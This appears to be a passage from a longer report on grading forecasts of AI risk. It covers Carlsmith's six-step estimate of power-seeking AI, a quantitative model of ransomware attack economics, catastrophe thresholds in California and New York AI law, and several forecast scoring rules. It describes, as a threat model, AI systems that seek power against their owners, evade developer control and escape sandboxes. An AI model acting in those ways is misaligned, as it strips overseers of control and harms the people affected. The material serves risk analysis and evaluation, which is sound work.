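In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on a whole AI threat model. Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The steps concern AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out.

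| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far | Part of the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | Cause |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Cause |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Cause |
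| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | Mechanism and magnitude |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Consequence |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential) | 95% | 5.1% | Consequence |

A grader needs the third column, which is the running product of the second. The 40% for step 5 applies only if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage. If they never do, a grader can't score the 40% but can still score the 5.4% as a forecast of something that didn't happen.

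Step 5 could also count as a magnitude, since Carlsmith describes power-seeking that will "scale" until humanity is disempowered. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates the argument, lists steps 5 and 6 as consequences. It also omits the trillion-dollar figure from step 4 and claims only that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

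Leaving out the dollar threshold lets readers score the mechanism separately. Carlsmith's 65% covers power-seeking and a trillion dollars of damage together. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and more than the roughly $770 billion he cites for Chernobyl. Suppose that by 2070 AI systems have seized computers and money against their owners' wishes and done $50 billion of damage. Step 4 would be false, although the mechanism had appeared. Carlsmith wrote that he expected "a good number of warning shots" before any very large failure, but he didn't say how likely they were or how big they would be. Probabilities for a few lower thresholds, say $1 billion and $100 billion, would have recorded both.

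Carlsmith says that the premises are too imprecise to "forecast" in the sense that prediction markets require. He treats 5% as slightly too low, because a catastrophe could also happen without all six steps being true. The number of steps may also affect the answer, since people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and adding steps therefore tends to lower the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. He admitted that this wasn't much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

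### Multiplying attempts, success and harm

Crimes that already happen thousands of times a year allow a more detailed calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, using a method that builds on the work of Touzet and colleagues. Each one has the same form:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

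One of them covers ransomware attacks on companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees. The team first estimated a baseline in which AI gives the attackers no real help, so they could later measure AI's effect. They started with about 700 criminals and gangs who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of these were organised groups of about ten people, that 80 of those groups targeted companies of this size, that 32 of those both locked and stole the victim's files, and that about 10 of those broke in through software flaws. They compared estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year for each group and settled on 200.

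An attack succeeds only if all eight steps do, from breaking in to getting the stolen files out. Each step has a 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives about 8%. Elsewhere the team uses a round 10%, and assumes that about 30% of successful attacks end in a payment. If 10 groups make a total of 2,000 attempts a year, 200 succeed and 60 end in a payment. At about $100,000 each, the ransoms total $6 million a year, not counting other damage to the victims.

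A model like this helps a grader see why a forecast got the size wrong. If criminals collected only $600,000, there might have been fewer groups, better defences or smaller payments than expected. Checking each factor also shows when a forecast was right by luck, for example because there were twice as many attacks as expected but only half the expected success rate.

Most of the uncertainty is about quantities. Murray and colleagues give a plausible range of 1 to 40 for the number of groups and 75 to 500 for each group's yearly attempts, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000. The team then asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. People who agree on how an attack works can apparently still disagree a lot about how much of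 it there will be. The team also had a language model simulate five experts. On average its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones, but its quantities were up to 70% lower.

The formula also leaves out how people react. A profitable attack attracts more criminals, and heavy losses persuade companies to improve their defences, so the factors don't stay fixed. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and say that nobody should read them as a forecast, but turning them into one would take little work. The team draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The share of runs above $10 million gives the probability that average yearly damage exceeds that amount, though the damage in a single year could differ a lot from the average.

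### Thresholds that already exist in law

Forecasters who don't want to invent their own thresholds can borrow one from legislators. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, says that a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An advanced AI model must also have contributed materially in one of three ways:

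- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

This has the mechanisms, units and threshold that a scoreable threat model needs, but no date or probability. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. That rule is worth copying because a minor incident could easily reduce a company's market value by billions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

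Legislators chose these thresholds to decide what companies must do, and the thresholds have some drawbacks for grading forecasts. An incident that seriously injures 51 people falls in the same category as one that kills a million. Because they apply to a "single incident", two thousand AI-run frauds of $500 million each would add up to Carlsmith's trillion dollars without any of them reaching the legal threshold. The numbers can also change. An earlier version of SB 53, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, required more than 100 people, and PYMNTS, a business news site, reported a threshold of 100 or more in an earlier version of the RAISE Act. An incident that injured 70 people would be catastrophic under the newer definitions but not the older ones, so a forecast should state the number itself instead of referring to "the legal definition".

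Both laws also contain a lower threshold. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes any death or bodily injury, and developers must report such incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. The summaries will be anonymous and the individual reports will be exempt from public records requests, so graders may learn the number of incidents but not how severe each one was.

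### How much credit a mechanism deserves

A forecaster who predicts something that everyone expects has shown very little. One way to measure this is to compare the forecaster's probability with one that a reference forecaster gave at the same time:

credit = forecaster's probability of what happened / reference probability of what happened

For instance, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who had said 50% that year would have a credit of 50/2.3, or about 22. If no AI had managed it, the same person would have scored 50/97.7, or about 0.5, so the forecast carried a risk. By contrast, if the reference forecaster gave a 99% chance that AI would "get better at maths", someone who predicted it with complete certainty would earn only 100/99, or about 1.01.

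A grader gives a vague mechanism too much credit by scoring it as if it had predicted the specific event that happened. Suppose any of 20 unrelated events, each with a 10% chance, could confirm the warning that "AI will destabilise society". The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If credit is the forecaster's probability divided by the reference probability, even a forecaster who was certain of the warning should get at most 100/88, or 1.14. But after one of the events happens, people tend to remember how unlikely that event was. Dividing by its 10% gives a credit of 10, almost nine times too much. The reference probability has to be for the warning as its author worded it.

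A forecast can also be too specific. Carlsmith warns that overly precise premises can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". If the hospital forecast had named a particular gang and AI model, it would probably fail even if agents were attacking hospitals every week. The details to include are those that would change how worried people should be.

### Old warnings without numbers

Most existing warnings have no thresholds or probabilities, so someone has to supply them before a grader can do much. The author is the best person to do this, provided the outcome is still unknown. Once it is known, the author has a reason to remember meaning something close to it, and critics have a reason to claim the warning meant something far from it.

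A fairer method is to ask at least two people, one sympathetic to the warning and one sceptical, to write down what it meant before anyone calculates a score. They should use only the original text and what people knew when it was published, much like the careful 2024 reader in the scorecard for *Situational Awareness*. Readers who don't know the outcome would be better still, but they are hard to find for well-known AI predictions.

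The readings may differ widely. Amodei's warning that AI could take over the entire internet might mean that agents control most connected computers, or only that they cut off a whole country for a day. "Could" might mean 5%, 20% or 50%. If neither event happens by September 2027, a penalty equal to the square of the probability would be 0.0025, 0.04 or 0.25, so the penalty at 50% is a hundred times the penalty at 5%. If agents cut off one country for a day but don't control most connected computers, the warning comes true only under the looser reading.

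The grader should publish the result for every reading instead of choosing one in the middle. If the warning scores badly on all of them, its defenders can't blame the interpretation. If the verdict depends on the reading, the grader should report that the warning was too vague to settle the question. Carlsmith similarly tried low and high values for all six steps of his own estimate, and the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. A reader reconstructing an estimate from someone else's single sentence shouldn't expect a narrower range.

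Authors also change their minds, so each number needs a date. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to over 10% in May 2022, and a grader should score the two figures as separate forecasts. When a warning is still open, it is simpler to ask the forecaster what an unclear phrase means. Amodei's twelve months run until next September, so there is still time to ask him what he meant by "the entire internet".

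## Scores for ordered categories of severity

Once a forecast has severity thresholds, a grader can put the outcome into one of the categories they define and count how many categories off the forecast was. To combine many comparisons into one score, the grader also has to decide how much worse a large error is than a small one.

The Heidke score, which dates from a 1926 paper on forecasts of wind strength, avoids that decision. It counts only the forecasts in exactly the right category and compares them with the number that a random guesser would get right:

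Heidke score = (correct − correct by chance) / (total − correct by chance)

This is the skill formula again, with random guessing as the reference, so higher is better. Suppose two forecasters each make 40 forecasts on a scale from 0 (no serious harm) to 3 (catastrophe). Each category occurs ten times, and each forecaster predicts it ten times, six of them correctly. Forecaster A confuses only neighbouring categories, 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Forecaster B confuses 1 with 2 and 0 with 3, so B predicts no serious harm before four catastrophes and predicts a catastrophe four times when no serious harm occurs.

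| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong by one category | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong by three categories | 0 | 8 |
| **Heidke score** | **0.47** | **0.47** |

Random guessing would get 10 of the 40 right, so both forecasters score (24 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.47. B's record is clearly worse, but the formula doesn't account for the size of a mistake.

In *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, Livezey (2004) listed this among the faults of the Heidke score and urged the US Climate Prediction Center to replace it. The centre had argued for keeping the score because its customers were used to it, but Livezey replied that they "generally don't understand the Heidke score anyway".

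### Points for being close

Livezey's preferred replacement, the Gerrity score, belongs to a family that Gandin and Murphy proposed in 1992. Each combination of forecast and outcome earns or loses a set number of points, and the grader averages the points over all the forecasts. *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service* (Kluepfel, 2004) gives the points for three equally common categories.

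| | Low observed | Medium observed | High observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low forecast** | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| **Medium forecast** | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| **High forecast** | −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

An error of two categories carries four times the penalty of an error of one. Each row also adds up to zero, so a forecaster who always says "low" gains nothing on average. Scores with this property are *equitable*, which *Equitability revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) defines partly as giving random and constant forecasts the same expected score. Under an equitable score, Finley would not have lost to someone who always forecast "no tornado". With the matching points for four categories, forecaster A scores 0.64 and forecaster B scores 0.38.

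Unfortunately, the Gerrity score works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster happens in 1% of cases and the forecaster can only warn or not warn. The points are then:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 99 | −1 |
| **No warning** | −1 | 0.01 |

If the chance of disaster is *p*, a warning scores 99*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and staying silent scores about 0.01(1 − *p*) − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1%, the base rate. A forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 2% should therefore warn, although 49 out of 50 such warnings will be false alarms.

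Taggart and colleagues object that false alarms on this scale would destroy public trust in a warning service, and that a miss and a false alarm both lose one point even though a miss usually does more damage. The only large number in the table is the 99 points for a correct warning, which is large because the disaster is rare. A correct warning of an equally rare but harmless event would earn just as many points.

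The best threshold for warning also changes as the record grows. Someone who starts with no idea of the base rate does best by warning when the chance of an event exceeds (events so far + 1) / (forecasts so far + 2). If no events have occurred, that threshold is 5% after 18 forecasts and 2% after 48, so the same warning would imply a different minimum probability from one year to the next.

A few rare events can also dominate the score. Kluepfel lists Gerrity scores for American wind forecasts in seven categories, the highest being wind above 32 knots. Of the 28,064 forecasts in 2001, nine were for cases in that top category. Forecasters got one of the nine right and scored 0.38. In 2004 they got eight out of ten right and scored 0.53. Each correct forecast in the top category added almost 0.02 to the score, so those few cases explain most of the improvement. The problem is worse for AI because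 some of the predicted catastrophes have never happened, so their base rate in any record is zero and the reward for a correct warning would be infinite.

### Penalties from thresholds, weights and α

Taggart and colleagues designed the FIRM score (Fixed Risk Multicategorical) so that forecasters know every penalty before they forecast. Whoever sets it up chooses the severity thresholds, a weight for how much it matters to be on the correct side of each one, and the *risk parameter* α, a number between 0 and 1. The penalty at each threshold is α times its weight for a miss and (1 − α) times its weight for a false alarm. A forecast's total penalty is the sum of the penalties at all the thresholds between the forecast and the outcome.

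For a made-up example, take the yearly damage done by AI agents that break into company networks.

| Category | Damage in the year | Weight of the threshold below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to $1 million | |
| 1 | $1 million to $100 million | 1 |
| 2 | $100 million to $10 billion | 2 |
| 3 | Over $10 billion | 4 |

With α = 0.75, the penalty for a miss is three times the penalty for a false alarm at the same threshold. A forecast of category 3 when the outcome is category 1 produces false alarms at the top two thresholds, for a penalty of 0.25 × (2 + 4) = 1.5. A forecast of category 0 with the same outcome produces a miss at the lowest threshold, for a penalty of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

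| | 0 observed | 1 observed | 2 observed | 3 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 forecast** | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| **1 forecast** | 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **2 forecast** | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| **3 forecast** | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a chance *q* that the outcome will exceed a threshold with weight *w*. The expected penalty is (1 − α) × *w* × (1 − *q*) for a forecast above the threshold and α × *w* × *q* for a forecast below it. The higher forecast has the lower expected penalty whenever *q* is greater than 1 − α. The weight cancels out of this comparison, so it affects the size of the penalty but not the best forecast.

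The score therefore comes with an instruction to forecast the highest category for which the chance of that category or worse exceeds 1 − α. With α = 0.75 the cutoff is 25%, and with α = 0.9 it is 10%. This works because the thresholds are nested, so an outcome that crosses one threshold also crosses every lower one.

In the hospital ransomware forecast, the chances of passing $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion were 40%, 15%, 4% and 0.5%. With these same probabilities, the correct forecast changes with α. It is "$1 million to $10 million" at α = 0.75, "$10 million to $100 million" at α = 0.9, and "$100 million to $1 billion" at α = 0.99.

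The *cost-loss model*, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, links the FIRM score to practical decisions. Suppose a hospital can spend $250,000 on protection that would prevent a $1 million loss from an attack. It should pay whenever the chance of an attack is above 25%, the cost divided by the loss. A false alarm wastes $250,000. If the forecast misses an attack, the hospital loses $1 million, but it would have spent $250,000 even with a perfect forecast, so the error adds only $750,000.

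The ratio of those two amounts is 3 to 1, which gives α = 0.75. In general, α equals 1 minus the ratio of cost to loss. When there are several thresholds, the hospital in the model takes a further protective step at each one. The ratio of cost to loss is the same for every step, but more money is at stake where the weight is higher. The average FIRM score over many forecasts is then the average amount that imperfect forecasts cost the hospital.

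### Two rain forecasts with nearly the same score

Taggart and colleagues tried the score on two sets of daily rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, covering two years from April 2019. An automated system produced one set. Meteorologists at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adjusted the other by hand, and the bureau published it as the official forecast. The thresholds were 50 mm ("heavy") and 100 mm ("very heavy"), with weights of 1 and 4 and α = 0.75. The researchers used the 25% cutoff to turn the probabilities in each set into categories. The table gives the total penalties and the Heidke and Gerrity scores calculated from the same counts.

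| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in the right category, out of 78,713 | 78,147 | 77,894 |
| Penalty from misses | 483.0 | 280.5 |
| Penalty from false alarms | 72.3 | 286.8 |
| **Total FIRM penalty (lower is better)** | **555.3** | **567.3** |
| Heidke score (higher is better) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gerrity score (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The FIRM totals differ by about 2%, which isn't statistically significant, but the two systems made very different mixes of errors. Misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official one's. Very heavy rain fell on 114 occasions, and the automated system gave no warning at all before 37 of them, against 13 for the official forecast. But the official forecast predicted very heavy rain 219 times and was right only 65 times.

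The split also shows how each system could improve. The official forecast would have scored 7% better if it had warned only when the chance reached about 34%. The automated system would have scored 3% better if it had lowered its threshold to about 16%. The Heidke scores alone don't show that the two systems needed opposite corrections.

The Gerrity score strongly favours the official forecast because it issued more of the severe warnings. A correct forecast of very heavy rain earns about 419 points, while predicting very heavy rain on a day without even heavy rain loses 1 point. When the rain is heavy but not very heavy, a correct forecast earns 74.6 points and a forecast of very heavy rain earns 74.1. If graders used this score for AI warnings, people could exaggerate the size of a rare harm and lose almost no points.

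### When a half-right warning beats a denial

Suppose one person forecast category 3 damage from AI agents, another forecast category 0, and the outcome was category 1. The first was right that agents would do damage but predicted far too much of it. The second was closer on the scale but wrongly predicted no serious damage. Their FIRM penalties depend on α.

| α | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Warner (category 3) | Sceptic (category 0) |
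|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 6/7 (about 0.86) | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The warner's penalty is 6 × (1 − α) and the sceptic's is α, so they are equal at α = 6/7. The sceptic should rank higher if a miss is less than six times as bad as a false alarm, and the warner should rank higher if it is more than six times as bad. Two people who weigh these errors differently can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about who did better. Part of the disagreement between Futrelle and Jones over the sandbox escapes may be of this kind, and more evidence about the escapes wouldn't settle that part.

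Which forecast scores better also depends on how severe the outcome is. If damage had reached category 2, the two penalties would be equal at α = 4/7, where a miss is only 1⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. If the outcome were in category 0 or 3, one of the two forecasts would be exactly right and would have the lower penalty at any α.

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, giving catastrophe an enormous weight worsens the score of the person who warned of it, because the weight also multiplies the penalty for a false alarm. Many people would find this surprising, since they might expect the weight to favor that person.

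| Weights of the three thresholds | How much worse a miss must be for the warner to win |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | More than 2 times |
| 1, 2, 4 | More than 6 times |
| 1, 10, 100 | More than 110 times |

Defenders of a half-right warning therefore need to argue that misses are much worse than false alarms at the same level of harm, not just that the harm would be terrible.

They also have to accept that a high α makes the warning a weaker claim. At α = 0.9, the instruction is to forecast category 3 whenever its chance exceeds 10%, so the forecast means only that the warner thought the chance was above 10%. A warner can't use α = 0.9 to get a good grade and then describe the same forecast as a prediction that catastrophe was likely. A third person who had forecast category 1 would have a penalty of 0 at every α and with every set of weights. This score would therefore rank the moderate forecaster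 first, though people with moderate forecasts tend to get little attention in these arguments.

### Errors close to a threshold

With fixed categories, $99 million of damage is in category 1 and $101 million is in category 2, although the difference is negligible. Taggart and colleagues address this with a *discounting distance*. If the outcome falls on the wrong side of a threshold but within that distance of it, the penalty is proportional to how far the outcome is from the threshold. At the discounting distance or beyond, the full penalty applies.

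The New York snow forecasts can be scored with thresholds at 6, 12 and 20 inches, equal weights of 1 and α = 0.75. The Weather Channel's forecast of 12 to 18 inches has one false alarm and a penalty of 0.25, while the Weather Service's forecast of 20 to 30 inches has two false alarms and a penalty of 0.5. These scores separate two forecasts that looked identical in a yes/no table with a threshold of 12 inches.

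A discounting distance of 5 inches reduces the penalty when the snowfall misses a threshold by less than that. Central Park's 9.8 inches was 2.2 inches short of the 12-inch threshold, so the penalty for the false alarm there falls to 0.25 × 2.2/5 = 0.11. The snowfall was more than 10 inches short of the 20-inch threshold, so the Weather Service still gets the full 0.25 penalty for that false alarm. The total penalties become 0.11 and 0.36.

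Discounting also changes which category a forecaster should choose. In one of the paper's examples, there is a 30% chance of rain, with an average of 20 mm if it does rain. At α = 0.75 without discounting, the forecaster should name the category containing about 3.6 mm, since there is a 25% chance of more than that. If penalties grow with distance without limit, that amount rises to about 12 mm, because the penalty for missing 50 or 100 mm of rain would be so large.

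Many AI threat models assign a large chance to little harm and a small chance to enormous harm. The unlimited version takes the enormous harm into account, but it requires the forecaster to estimate the average size of that harm. For the worst AI risks that would be mostly guesswork, so a limited distance is safer. Both versions require the grader to know the actual amount of damage, because the category alone doesn't show how close the outcome was to a threshold.

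### Scoring several levels of confidence

A single category also gives little information about the forecaster's confidence. A forecaster who names category 3 at α = 0.9 might think its chance is 11% or 95%. Taggart and Wilke score a more detailed forecast called a *risk matrix*, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. For each level of severity, the forecaster picks a band of likelihood. The grader then checks the forecast against every boundary between bands. At a 10% boundary, the penalty is 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a miss. At a 70% boundary, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.3.

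The paper gives an example forecast for Sydney with probability boundaries at 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster chose "likely" (40% to 70%) for more than 100 mm of rain, and "possible" (10% to 40%) for both more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. The rainfall was 136 mm.

| Level of severity | Forecast | Did it happen? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 mm | Likely | Yes | 0.3, for staying below the 70% boundary |
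| Over 150 mm | Possible | No | 0.1, for going above the 10% boundary |
| Over 200 mm | Possible | No | 0.1, for going above the 10% boundary |
| **Total** | | | **0.5** |

A forecaster who had called all three "unlikely" would receive a penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8, all from the first row. The Sydney forecaster receives a small penalty for treating 200 mm as possible, but a far larger one for firmly predicting it. This would be a fairer way to score an AI researcher who says that small incidents are likely and a catastrophe is possible.

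The matrix also allows α to change with severity. Many people would want that for AI because they think society can recover from a missed nuisance but perhaps not from a missed catastrophe. Taggart and colleagues advise public warning services against varying α in the basic FIRM score, because the category that scores best can then be a strange choice. In one of their examples, the middle of three categories has a 68% chance, but the forecaster does best by naming either the lowest or the highest. A risk matrix avoids this because the forecaster does not have to choose a single category.

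In Taggart and Wilke's imaginary river town, residents say that a miss is as bad as a false alarm at the 3-metre threshold, three times as bad at 4 metres and four times as bad at 6. The town should therefore warn of flooding at these levels when its chance reaches 50%, 25% and 20% respectively. Residents also rate the importance of the three decisions at 1, 3 and 10. The *warning score* is a simpler form of the risk-matrix score that counts only these three decisions.

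If the river reaches 3.5 metres, the penalty is 0.25 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.75 after the highest warning and 0.5 with no warning. If it reaches 6.5 metres, the penalty is zero after the highest warning and 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.75 with no warning. A town that often gets needless warnings could therefore be better off than one that gets none, depending on how often big floods come.

### Who chooses α and the weights

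α and the weights are value judgements, so a grader who dislikes a forecaster could choose numbers that make the forecaster look bad. The choice of weights can change the ranking, as Taggart and Wilke found when they compared forecasts of the rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. A single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF did better than never warning at all with one set of weights, but worse with the other four.

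People who use simpler scores also make a judgement about values, usually without noticing. Counting correct forecasts treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to choosing α = 0.5. In the 1% example, the Gerrity score leads to the same warnings as α = 0.99.

The best protection is to declare α and the weights before anyone knows the outcome. Taggart and Wilke recommend this for weather services and would ideally tell the forecasters too, so that they know where to put their effort. A company can work out α from its own costs and losses, but for public warnings someone has to ask the people affected, as in the river town. False alarms also reduce public trust, but a study by LeClerc and Joslyn, which Taggart and colleagues cite, suggests that this effect is moderate and that giving people clear probabilities does more to build trust.

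Weights are harder to choose for AI. When nobody can measure the losses from forecast errors, Taggart and colleagues suggest dividing 1 by the base rate of each level of severity. This again substitutes rarity for harm, although α still sets the probability at which to warn. It also can't work for events that have never happened. Weights needn't rise with severity. In *The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score*, a tutorial for the free software package `scores`, the threshold for a gale has a weight of 2 and the threshold for a storm, which is worse, has 1. A grader might choose similar weights for AI harms if the main decision is whether to take any precautions.

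Most AI warnings that people want to grade are several years old, and nobody declared an α for them, so the grader should report results for a wide range of α. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) recommends Murphy diagrams, which show how well forecasts perform for users who would act at different probabilities. When comparing only two forecasts, the grader can publish the point where the ranking changes, for example by writing "The warner did better if you think a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm." Readers can then apply their own values, as long as the grader also repeats the calculation with other weights.

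A single case provides little evidence about who forecasts better, even with a carefully chosen score. Suppose a warner gives catastrophe a 10% chance, a sceptic gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. The sceptic had given that result a 99% chance and the warner 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. About 20 independent warnings of this kind, all without a catastrophe, would raise the factor to nearly 7.

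Mild exaggeration is especially hard to detect. Taggart and Wilke simulated a million days of heat warnings by different forecasters. One forecaster warned too readily, acting at chances of 5%, 20% and 40% instead of the prescribed 10%, 30% and 50%. This forecaster's average warning score was only about 5% worse than that of a forecaster who had the same information and followed the instructions. Another forecaster followed the instructions but knew much less about the day's weather, and scored about three times as badly.

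## Scores for probability distributions and rare disasters

A forecaster can give an exact probability for every category instead of a single category or a band of likelihood. The grader then doesn't have to choose a cutoff for warnings. Here are three made-up forecasts of the yearly damage from AI agents that break into company networks, using the same four categories as before.

| | 0: up to $1 million | 1: $1 million to $100 million | 2: $100 million to $10 billion | 3: over $10 billion |
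|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarmed** | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| **Dismissive** | 85% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| **Moderate** | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Suppose the damage is $20 million, which is in category 1. Then the alarmed forecast was too high and the dismissive one too low.

Three standard scores apply to forecasts like these. All of them are proper, and lower is better. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities:

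Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of category i, and oᵢ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. The alarmed forecast scores 0.05² + (0.15 − 1)² + 0.30² + 0.50² = 1.07.

The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability of what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the category that occurred)

The alarmed forecaster gave category 1 a 15% chance, so the penalty is −ln 0.15 = 1.90.

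The *ranked probability score* (RPS), which Epstein introduced in 1969, works with the thresholds between categories:

RPS = Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

Pₖ is the forecast chance of passing threshold k, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome passed it and 0 if not. The alarmed forecaster gave a 95% chance of passing $1 million, 80% of passing $100 million and 50% of passing $10 billion. The damage passed only the $1 million threshold, so the penalty is (0.95 − 1)² + 0.80² + 0.50² = 0.89.

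| | Brier | Logarithmic | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarmed** | 1.07 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| **Dismissive** | 1.53 | 2.30 | 0.73 |
| **Moderate** | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The moderate forecast does best by a wide margin on every score, but the ranking of the other two depends on the score. The alarmed forecast beats the dismissive one on the logarithmic score because it gave the actual result a 15% chance instead of 10%. It also does better on the Brier score, partly for the same reason and partly because it spread its wrong probability over several categories. The dismissive forecast put 85% on a single wrong category, and the Brier score squares errors, which penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

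Neither score depends on the order of the categories. Swapping the labels of categories 0 and 3 would leave every Brier and logarithmic score unchanged. That is fine for a forecast of rain, snow or sleet, but not for a forecast of severity. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own scorecard for storm forecasts, which gives the same penalty for being wrong by one level of risk as by four.

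The RPS does depend on the order, and splitting it by threshold shows why the alarmed forecast loses.

| Threshold | Did damage pass it? | Alarmed | Dismissive | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| $100 million | No | 0.6400 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| $10 billion | No | 0.2500 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| **RPS** | | **0.89** | **0.73** | **0.09** |

The dismissive forecaster's penalty comes almost entirely from the lowest threshold, and the alarmed forecaster's from the two higher ones. If passing the lowest threshold just means the mechanism has appeared, these rows separate errors about the mechanism from errors about the magnitude, so a grader should publish the rows as well as the total.

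### Objections to the ranked probability score

The US Climate Prediction Center, which Livezey had urged to give up the Heidke score, also uses a skill score based on the RPS. *Seasonal Verification Part 3*, an article on the US government's climate website, gives the example of a forecast with a 27% chance of below-normal temperatures, 33% of near-normal and 40% of above-normal. If above-normal temperatures follow, the RPS is 0.27² + 0.60² = 0.43. Giving each category one chance in three would have scored 0.56, so the forecast has a skill score of about 0.22. The centre's average skill score since 1995 is only about 0.02, partly because seasonal forecasters can rarely justify probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

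Some statisticians don't think a near miss deserves any credit. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues against using the ranked probability score (RPS) for football, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Constantinou and Fenton had recommended the score using five invented matches. In one, the home team wins. The first forecast gave a home win 57%, a draw 33% and an away win 10%, and the second gave them 60%, 20% and 20%. The RPS slightly favours the first forecast (0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better), although the second gave the home win a higher probability.

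Wheatcroft replies that nobody can tell from one match which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. In simulations of many matches, the logarithmic score identified a perfect forecaster faster than the RPS or the Brier score did. This is a good argument for the logarithmic score when there are many outcomes and the aim is to find the best forecaster. It matters less for AI threat models, because they usually have few outcomes and people also want to know how far off a warning was.

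Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, supports the RPS for grading the severity of disease in medical images but objects that it favours symmetrical forecasts. If the middle of three categories occurs, a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% scores better than one of 45%, 50% and 5%, even though the second gave the right category a higher probability. Galdran instead averages the errors at the thresholds before squaring, but the resulting score is no longer proper. Someone who thinks all three categories are equally likely expects a penalty of 0.20 for saying so and 0.17 for claiming to be certain of the middle one. The ordinary RPS is the safer choice for AI warnings because it doesn't reward people for claiming more certainty than they have.

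More seriously, the RPS barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it happens. At that threshold their RPS penalties are 0.98 and 1.00, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. Much of the argument about extreme AI risks is over differences of this kind, so it makes sense to report the logarithmic score too.

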